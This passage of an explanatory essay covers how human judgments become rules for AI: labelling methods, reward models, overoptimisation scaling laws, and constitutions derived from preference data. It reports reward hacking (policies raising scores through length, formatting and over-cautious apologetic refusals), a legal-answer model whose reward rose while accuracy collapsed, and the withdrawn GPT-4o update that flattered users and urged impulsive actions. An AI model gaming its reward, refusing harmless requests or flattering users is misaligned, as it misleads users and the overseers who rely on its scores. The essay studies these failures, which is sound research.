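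For comments, better labels improved accuracy more than a larger model did. Replacing ALBERT, a small language model, with the larger BERT improved accuracy by 2.12% when both learned from feature reports. Keeping ALBERT but training it on direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.54%. However, results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, and for some models the difference was not statistically significant in a paired test.

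Giving the people who label data a clearer rulebook wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, which encourages labellers to express their own beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them all to apply one shared standard. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that a labeller can do either while only describing a text. For example, she might use a platform's detailed definition to decide whether a comment is hateful without deciding whether it violates the platform's policy.

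*New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*, a summary by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, overstates the evidence by concluding that factual data will produce AI systems that apply norms more harshly than humans do. The study found this for four short lists of prohibitions and one pool of online workers, and its text limits the claim to those settings and participants. A rule consisting of permissions or excuses might produce the opposite error.

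### When a rule's wording and purpose conflict

Someone judging whether a rule was broken may consider its purpose as well as its wording. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people to apply rules in cases where the two sometimes conflict. One rule bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates its wording but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse. Other stories involved dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and the shooting of wild animals. Each participant read four versions of each story, one for each combination of whether the wording and the purpose were violated, and rated how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

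Both wording and purpose affected the ratings, so for these participants, whether a visitor broke the rule did not depend only on whether he wore shoes. This experiment did not repeat the earlier one, because no group reported the facts alone, but it suggests another source of the gap. People who judged the school meals may have considered whether a meal was unhealthy enough to matter. The added-context group also knew that the question concerned healthy meals, but a person can know a rule's purpose and still describe a meal without using that purpose to reach a verdict.

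Nunes and colleagues gave the same task to four language models (Llama 3.2, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o). Half of the stories had been online for years, so the models might have learned the human answers to them. The researchers wrote the other half after the models' training data ended. The models relied on both wording and purpose in the new stories too. People unexpectedly gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories than in the old ones, and all four models shifted in the same direction. This is good evidence that the models were doing more than repeating published answers.

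The models' answers varied less than people's, even after the researchers adjusted the models' randomness setting to bring the two closer. The typical spread of answers to the same question (the standard deviation) was 1.16 for people and under 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Developers who replaced twenty human labellers with twenty runs of one of these models might get a similar average but would learn less about which cases people dispute.

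In a later experiment with newer models, Nunes and colleagues varied how much a model reasoned before it answered. For most of the models, this made no detectable difference. They think this suggests that the models usually apply rules using an understanding of the words they already have, and don't need to work out each case at length. But GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to a rule's purpose when they reasoned for longer.

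## Reward models trained on human comparisons

The people who judged the school meals could read the policy they were applying. A reward model is a rule made of millions or billions of numbers, so nobody can check it by reading it. Developers also train a second model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. The meal experiment had no equivalent step, such as a caterer trying thousands of menus until one passed.

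### From choices to scores

Developers usually start with a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating answers that people wrote. They then show people a request with two answers and ask which is better, since comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public collection of such choices. When someone asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer.

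Several rules could explain this choice. The person probably chose the answer because it gave the right name, but a rule that favours longer answers, or answers that end with a warning, would have led to the same choice. More comparisons help only if some of them separate these features, for instance by pairing a short correct answer with a long wrong one.

The developers next fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. A formula from 1952, the *Bradley–Terry model*, turns the scores of two answers into the chance that a person prefers the first:

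> P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Developers adjust the reward model's parameters so that the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

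The predicted chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change none of the predictions. The comparisons can show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good. The formula also assumes that one score per answer fits everybody. If seven people in ten prefer answer A to answer B, A's fitted score is about 0.85 points higher, whether all ten were nearly indifferent or seven felt strongly one way and three the other. People also don't always make the same choice when asked again.

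### Searching for high scores

In the last step, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*. In a simpler method, *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers to a request and the developers keep the one with the highest score, without further training.

Both methods move the answers away from those of the starting model, and researchers measure how far with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For many answers from the new policy, they divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, take the natural logarithm, and average the results. The divergence is zero if each answer has the same probability under the new policy as under the starting model. If the starting model refused a request one time in a hundred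 and the new policy always refuses it, with the same mix of wordings, the divergence for that request is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9.

During training, developers commonly reduce the average score by a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

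### Why accuracy on ordinary answers is not enough

To test a reward model, developers hold back some of the comparisons and count how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. This tests how well it predicts human judgments, but mostly on ordinary answers, because the pairs usually come from the starting model.

Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one kind of bad answer, which the starting model produces once in every 1,000 answers, and ranks all other answers perfectly. Only about one random pair in 500 contains such an answer, so the reward model ranks about 99.8% of held-out pairs correctly. But if developers generate 1,000 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, they have a 63% chance of keeping a bad answer, and with 10,000 answers they are almost certain to keep one.

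The friends would meet a case like the deathbed promise only by chance, but a search for high scores is much more likely to reach such cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. The score for these answers can depend mostly on features that merely accompanied good answers in that data. The paper adds that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one might score equally well, and the fabricated one is often easier to produce.

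The problem also arises outside text. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies rewards given to robots based on camera images, cites several findings that accuracy at ranking fixed examples imperfectly predicts behaviour after optimisation. It also reports a reward model whose weakness was masked in the subset of cases that optimisation amplified.

Held-out accuracy still has some value. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that two of its reward models agreed with human judgments 75.6% and 81.2% of the time. Policies trained with the more accurate one averaged 40.9 on four automated benchmarks, against 38.2 for the other, and the order was the same when training began from a second model. This compares only two reward models, and the benchmarks did not use fresh human ratings, but it suggests that accuracy helps predict how well a policy will do when developers optimise moderately. My invented example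 shows why they can't rely on it when they optimise harder.

### The first scaling laws

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using *overoptimisation* to mean optimising a reward model so hard that true quality falls.

In one study, human labels would have cost too much, so researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

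Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas described the gold score well:

> Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
>
> Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The number α describes the early benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per request, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

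Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues also considered whether random noise could explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would then partly select for errors that happened to be positive, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Because the gold score fell, either the errors had a different distribution or the proxy was wrong more systematically. The distinction matters as it did with the friends' 20 verdicts, where a simple rule could smooth out scattered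 mistakes but not a shared prejudice.

### A cap set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. They imagine a large stock of possible answers, each with a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given request with probability p. A judge compares M pairs, which someone has picked without knowing the answers' quality or which answers the request will make relevant. A policy then uses these comparisons to choose an answer to a new request, while keeping its KL divergence from a starting policy, which knows nothing about quality, to at most K. Its expected gain in true quality is at most:

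> σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

"Min" means the smaller of the two quantities, so either the permitted divergence or the number of comparisons sets the limit.

The limit from divergence follows from a standard inequality, by which the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that has to stay near its starting point can't produce exceptional answers often enough to gain more than this.

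The other limit is the number of answers the judge has seen. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a particular request. Because the qualities are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers. The expected maximum of that many draws from a normal distribution grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

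With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the formula gives these limits, in standard deviations of true quality:

| Comparisons (M) | Divergence beyond which the cap stops rising | Cap on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.56 | 2.26 |
| 3,000 | 4.11 | 2.87 |
| 30,000 | 6.40 | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 8.70 | 4.17 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.00 | 4.69 |

Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million therefore raises the cap by only about half a standard deviation. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with log(pM). Allowing less than this gives up possible improvement, and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

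The cap holds however developers use the comparisons, even if the judge's choices are noisy, but developers may fall well short of it. The proof that a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of the cap when the numbers are very large uses a judge who compares every pair in a group of √(2M) answers. For 300,000 comparisons, that is about 775 answers, of which only about eight would be relevant to a request when p = 0.01. The best of eight is on average about 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical answer, well below the cap of 4.17.

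The simplified model also leaves out generalisation, which is the main reason for having a reward model. Developers want a reward model to carry judgments over to similar answers, but in the simplified model a judgment about one answer gives no information about the quality of an answer that nobody compared. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one request to another. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the formula describes reward models that do generalise.

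### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as their gold judge. They took 1,000 requests from a public collection, sampled 600 answers to each from a small language model, and used the gold model to compare 300 pairs of answers per request. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests, varied n in best-of-n, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain.

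For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain across ten training sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. The result was similar for the larger proxies and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the gold model's choices, the √log M curve fit slightly less well but still explained more than 94% of the variation.

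This is strong evidence that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √log M when that proxy's training choices were noisy. For the larger proxies trained on noiseless choices, √log M fitted significantly better. The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed, so the formula seems to hold even when its assumptions aren't exactly met.

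The peaks were visible only because the gold model scored every answer. A developer with only the proxy sees a score that keeps rising with n, and needs another source of judgment to know when to stop increasing n.

In both studies, a larger model replaces the human judges. No person rated the optimised answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defends the general method because a small model imitating a large one can simulate a large model imitating people. That is reasonable, but the studies measure how far one reward model departs from another. If both models overrate the same bad answers, a policy that produces those answers appears to have improved. People might also like some answers that the larger model rates poorly. The rise and fall in scores are well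 established when a model is the judge, but the size of the fall could be quite different with human judges.

### Apologies and other habits

Such errors often involve an answer's surface features. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, note that policies often raise their scores through length, formatting, emojis or particular strings of words, without giving better answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of answers that exploit a reward model, including over-cautious ones that begin with "I'm sorry" and long-winded ones about Christmas and cactus care.

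If people often preferred a polite refusal to a harmful answer, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to score apologies highly, whether or not there was a reason to refuse. Like the warning at the end of the answer about South Africa, "sorry" would often have appeared in the better answer without making it better. A policy trained on those scores might apologise even when a request was harmless.

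Penalizing one bad habit may lead a policy to develop another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a policy to write replies to people seeking psychological support, and adding a penalty whenever a new bad habit appeared. The penalty at step 117 of training was for restating the person's message in dense clinical language. Later penalties were for dashes and asides between nearly every clause (step 152), unprompted explanations of why a technique works (step 162), and repeated reassurance that the person need not do it perfectly (step 182). A person comparing two replies might reasonably like a little of each, but the comparisons apparently gave the reward model no good way to detect when there was too much.

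A related experiment separates the effect of searching for high reward from the effect of learning the reward from people. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a handwritten reward for legal citations, legal jargon and length. They trained a model with it on yes-or-no legal questions and compared the model's answers with an answer key. The model's reward climbed steadily, but its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of its responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. Its responses had grown to fill the length limit, leaving no room for the required last line.

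Sahoo and Shenk's experiment shows, using an answer key, that a policy can do much worse at its real task while its reward keeps rising. It doesn't show that a reward fitted to human choices would fail as badly, because no sensible person would have preferred the model's unfinished answers. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

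In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

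Users' ratings were one likely cause. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

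The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that removed only the rating signal, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these doubts alone. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

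This failure differs from the over-cautious apologies, where the reward model presumably overrated something people had not wanted. The users who tried the GPT-4o update did like it, so a reward based on their ratings may have predicted further ratings quite accurately. But those ratings conflicted with other human judgments, including the testers' impressions and OpenAI's written guidelines, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

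A user rating an answer that calls her business plan brilliant also has a personal stake in that answer, so she is not the impartial spectator whose judgment Adam Smith would have preferred. Her thumbs-up is real evidence that she enjoyed the answer but rather weak evidence that she would approve of it a month later, and ratings alone can't distinguish enjoyment from lasting approval.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when its metrics look good. If that policy had been in place in April, OpenAI might have stopped the update because of the testers' doubts.

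### Fresh human ratings after training

The A/B test shows that new ratings can mislead if the raters aren't in a good position to judge. Blinded comparisons, in which the raters don't know which model wrote which answer, are better evidence, particularly if the raters have no stake in the answers.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the clearest recent example, trained a policy by reinforcement learning, using rewards specified separately for each request. People and four language models then compared the trained policy's answers with those of the original model.

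| Judges | Trained policy preferred | Tie | Original model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | 50.7% | about 40.6% | 8.7% |
| Majority of language models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

Training helped by both measures. The trained policy led by 42 percentage points in the human ratings and 50 in the models' ratings, so the models' ratings overstated the improvement only moderately. This is evidence against the idea that optimisation generally ruins answers. But the study was small, its raters were not experts, and its rewards did not come from a single model fitted to human comparisons. It also compared only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether human ratings would eventually have fallen.

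*CogEvol* (2026) found that its reward scores were much higher than human ratings. It trained models to build educational web pages, with a language model as judge, and had people rate 128 pages from a small model before reinforcement learning and a stronger, larger model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25.

People may have used the lower part of the scale, and a reward that is too high by the same amount for every page still ranks pages correctly. The reward was also sometimes too low, since one automatic check gave zero to pages that a person could reasonably have given partial credit. The gap is a good reason not to read a reward of 0.54 as a human rating of 0.54, but it is weaker evidence that training went wrong. As in the other study, the judge was not a reward model fitted to comparisons.

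The evidence from people thus supports moderate optimisation but gives reason not to take the scores at face value. Gao and colleagues kept optimising against a fitted reward model and had an artificial judge rate the answers at each stage. Neither of the studies with people repeated this using human judges.

### How much the remedies help

The KL penalty is the most common remedy, but Gao and colleagues found that it did little more than stop training early. At any given divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score. The penalty only made the score level off sooner. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Stopping early is still useful if developers know when to stop, and the cap that Aouad and colleagues derived offers a rough guide.

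A limit on divergence can also fail to prevent dangerous changes. A small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little divergence, whereas a large but harmless change in style may reach the limit.

Some methods train the policy directly on human choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. With GPT-4 as the judge, the results fitted a formula similar to the one for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence, but it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. This would be expected if length is only one of many features that accompany good answers.

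Developers can also train several reward models and use the average or lowest of their scores, so that an answer has to score well on all of them. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. Averaging works best on errors that differ from one model to the next. If every model has learned from the same comparisons to score apologies highly, their average score for apologies will also be high.

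More and better comparisons also help. Policies trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which collected and curated much more data, averaged 40.9 on the automated benchmarks. Those trained with an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size averaged 31.6. The data may not explain the whole difference, because the two reward models also started from different versions of the Llama language model. The large gain doesn't contradict the square-root-of-a-logarithm formula, which covers the number of comparisons but not their quality.

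Huang and colleagues instead update the reward model during training, using information from inside the policy. In their tests, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. On an automated benchmark that corrects for length, the policy's win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5% for one language model and from 21.9% to 24.8% for another.

These improvements required no new human labels. For each request, the method labels the answer the reward model scores highest as preferred and the one it scores lowest as rejected. This can keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes, but if the model already ranks an apology above a useful answer, the update will reinforce that mistake. A person has to compare the policy's new answers to correct it.

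## Written constitutions derived from human choices

A reward model and a written constitution can be derived from the same human choices. With a constitution, people can remove a principle they never meant to teach, but the results still depend heavily on the system that applies it.

### Three sources of principles

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, in which developers write the principles themselves. A language model answers a request, criticises its answer against one principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. They then have it produce pairs of answers, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. These picks replace many of the human comparisons developers would otherwise collect.

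The people who wrote that first constitution presumably had cases in mind, but they didn't derive it from a recorded set of verdicts, so nobody can measure how well it fits their judgments. The same is true of a 2024 project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. More people had a say, but they still started from general statements.

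*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts instead with human choices between pairs of answers and looks for principles that would reproduce them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) also uses the reasons people gave for their choices. Both methods generalise from particular judgments, as the friends did with their four broken promises, so researchers can test how well the resulting principles fit those judgments and predict new ones.

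### From choices to principles

The inverse method looks for the list of principles that best satisfies this condition:

> Maximise the share of human choices that model M reproduces when it uses the list, where the list has at most n principles.

The model M is part of the definition, so the best list for one model may not be the best for another. Findeis and colleagues search for a good list in five steps:

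1. A language model sees a request, two answers and the human choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program represents the meaning of each principle as a string of numbers and groups similar principles together.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs of answers and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second, or is irrelevant.
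5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the human choices, and those relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

The first step is guesswork because several principles could explain any one choice. The method relies on the later steps to remove bad guesses, and when the researchers skipped testing and filtering, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

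The 10% threshold removes principles that match a few choices by accident, but it also removes sound principles about unusual cases. A principle about deathbed promises, for example, would almost never meet it.

### What the principles add

To find out how much the principles contribute, Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, with four people's choices for each pair. They derived constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with the human majority about as often when simply asked for the better answer as when given a constitution.

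GPT-4o's training had already taught it what people tend to like, so the constitution had little to add. The researchers therefore reversed every human choice, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one, and derived new constitutions from the reversed choices. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. When they repeated the test with 324 pairs for deriving principles and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%.

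The principles therefore contain information about the choices. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than guessing when it used the constitutions that had worked for GPT-4o. Claude models from Anthropic did better, though still somewhat worse than GPT-4o. A list of principles can describe people's choices well and still be of little use to a model that already strongly favors certain responses.

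Reading the principles can also reveal preferences that a developer may not want to pass on. One candidate principle favoured "overly lengthy" answers. It matched about 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots, and about 58% in PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries. A developer can delete this principle from the constitution before using it, but a preference for length inside a reward model is much harder to find and remove.

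Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can match people's choices without having influenced them, so the percentages don't show that anyone wanted long-winded answers.

The principles also depend on whose choices they summarise. In PRISM, people born in one region ranked a particular model unusually high, and people born in another ranked a different model unusually low. The first group's constitution favoured concise answers, while the second group's often favoured more detail. Each constitution helped GPT-4o reproduce its own group's choices but not the other group's. The researchers had too few choices to hold any back for testing, so they tested each constitution on the same choices it was derived from, and it might predict new ones less well.

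### Discoverers, annotators and executors

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) argues that a list of principles is not yet a rule for deciding cases. If one principle favours the shorter answer and another the more detailed one, the list doesn't determine which takes priority, so whoever applies it has to supply that part of the rule.

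The work of deriving and applying a constitution can be divided into three roles. A *discoverer* proposes principles from the human choices. An *annotator* applies one principle at a time to a pair of answers and records which answer it favours, or that it doesn't apply. An *executor* turns the whole list into a single choice. In the inverse method, a language model usually fills all three roles, so it is easy to overlook how much the executor contributes.

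The researchers compared five executors:

- A language model reads the list and both answers, and picks one.
- In a majority vote, each principle that applies has one vote.
- In a priority vote, the applicable principle with the best record decides alone.
- A decision tree, which is a kind of flowchart, asks how certain principles voted. A program learns the tree from the training choices.
- A program called LightGBM combines many small decision trees.

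They ran these on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, they searched for the 30 principles whose majority vote best matched the training choices, then tested them on held-out choices. They did this first with basic principles from the inverse method, then with principles they had refined. The table gives the average percentage of human choices each executor reproduced. Guessing would give 50%.

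| Executor | Basic principles, training choices | Basic principles, new choices | Refined principles, training choices | Refined principles, new choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4 | 64.5 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 65.2 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 62.5 |
| LightGBM | 68.8 | 61.3 | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| Decision tree | 63.2 | 58.0 | 67.2 | 62.3 |

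With basic principles, majority vote had the best fit of the five but lost almost nine percentage points on new choices, a clear case of overfitting. Some principles were extremely narrow, such as a preference for "more specific hashtags" in one AlpacaEval constitution. DeepSeek v3.1's chosen principles for AlpacaEval averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs they applied to, but half of them applied to at most about two of the 520 pairs. On the 128 new pairs, average accuracy fell to 59%, and half the principles never applied.

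The language model's accuracy fell by only about two points on new choices. The model could ignore the principle about hashtags and rely on its general ability to judge answers, which works equally well on old and new pairs. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the model rather than the constitution. This fits the earlier result that GPT-4o did about as well on AlpacaEval without a constitution.

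### One list, different choices

When the language model and majority vote applied the same basic principles, they made the same choice on 73.4% of new pairs. Two methods with their accuracy would have agreed on about 53% if their mistakes had been unrelated, so sharing the principles brings their choices closer together, though they still differed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one executor matched the human choice whenever the two differed. The averages in the table imply that the language model was the one that matched on about 15% of all pairs, and majority vote on about 11%. Replacing the language model with majority vote would therefore change the result for about one pair in four but lower accuracy by only four points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the change.

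Majority vote and priority vote resemble two positions in moral philosophy. In a majority vote, considerations compete, as Ross's duties do, although Ross didn't think all duties had equal weight. A priority vote uses a fixed ranking of concerns, and McDowell denied that any such ranking would give the right choice in every situation. On new choices, majority vote did better by less than a point with basic principles and by about two points with refined ones. Each average is uncertain by about two points either way, so these results hardly favour either position.

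Decision trees did slightly worse than counting votes, and Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a tree must exactly reproduce the majority vote of 29 principles. Any branch that ends in "choose the first answer" must check at least 15 votes for that answer, because otherwise the unchecked votes could reverse the result. The other 14 votes can be for either answer, so one branch covers at most 2¹⁴ combinations of votes. The first answer wins in 2²⁸ combinations, so the tree needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, branches. A priority vote among the same 29 principles needs only 59. A tree small enough for people to read will therefore tend to rely on a few leading principles, even when counting them all would work better.

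### One principle, different readings

Language models also disagree about how to apply a single principle. Clifford and colleagues took 10 basic principles from each of the six models and had all six apply them. On average, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle was relevant to a pair. When both marked it as relevant, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which answer it favoured. When one model applied the same principles twice, its results matched 87.0% of the time on relevance and 80.5% on the favoured answer.

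Much of the disagreement is therefore inconsistency within each model. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also accounts for a good part of it. Excluding that model raises average agreement about the favoured answer to about 75%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with one another between 78% and 80% of the time, nearly as often as models agreed with themselves. Stronger models may therefore interpret simple principles similarly, though they could also share misreadings.

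Models also derive different principles from the same choices. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each wrote a constitution and then applied it to new choices, reproducing 65.7% and 66.0% of them. DeepSeek's leading principles included expressing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's included inviting further elaboration and not mentioning earlier failures with a recipe. The two lists have little in common but predict choices about equally well, so reading only one may not show what people in PRISM cared about.

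### How well people predict one another

A score of 65% is about what a person would get on AlpacaEval, where four people judged each pair. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, one person's choice matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), the project that collected these choices, similarly reports 66% agreement between people and 65% between people and GPT-4.

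In tests by Clifford and colleagues, language models given basic principles correctly predicted the recorded choices on new AlpacaEval pairs 64.9% of the time on average, about as often as one more person would have.

A good judge can match the majority's preference more often than an individual person does, so the rate at which people agree with each other isn't a strict upper limit on a judge's accuracy. How much better a judge can do depends on how disagreement is distributed across the pairs of answers. Suppose 74% of people prefer the more popular answer in every pair. One person would then match the majority of three others about 66% of the time, but a judge who always chose the more popular answer would match it 83% of the time. If instead people agree completely on 31% of the pairs and are evenly split on the rest, one person would again match the majority about 66% of the time, but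 no judge could do better, because the majority on an evenly split pair can't be predicted better than chance. The best GPT-4 judge in the *AlpacaEval* documentation reached 69.2% without a derived constitution, which suggests that a judge can do at least slightly better than 66%.

The much cruder rule of always choosing the longer answer matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, while a majority vote over 30 basic principles averaged 61.3% on the new AlpacaEval pairs. The two figures come from slightly different sets of pairs, and the gap is too small to matter. The 30 principles were readable and applied by a transparent procedure, but they apparently predicted these choices no better than answer length did.

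These comparisons apply only to AlpacaEval. In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, people mostly judged answers in their own conversations, so most pairs have only one verdict. They may also have wanted different things from similar requests, and a single list can't predict these differences unless they show up in the conversation.

### Principles with exceptions

To refine the basic principles, Clifford and colleagues tested each candidate on up to 100 labelled pairs and dropped those that rarely applied or were often wrong. If a principle was right only slightly more often than chance, they showed a language model pairs where the principle had succeeded and pairs where it had failed, and asked for a better version.

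Many of the new principles came with exceptions. One required the executor to prefer the most correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Another favoured concrete features except when someone had asked for brevity. The friends revised "breaking a promise is wrong" in the same way, by looking at the cases it got wrong and adding an "unless".

Refinement raised the language model's accuracy on new choices only from 64.5% to 65.5%, but it raised majority vote's from 60.7% to 64.6%. The two executors also agreed on more of the new pairs, 78.4% instead of 73.4%. Someone who wants to know exactly how a constitution leads to each choice can therefore use majority vote with little loss of accuracy.

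But refining the principles did not make the models' interpretations much more consistent. Their agreement about the favoured answer rose by less than a percentage point, to 73.0%, and their agreement about relevance fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. The exceptions probably explain part of this, because they move some of the judgment from the executor to the annotator. The executor has fewer conflicts to settle, but the annotator now has to decide whether detail is "excessive".

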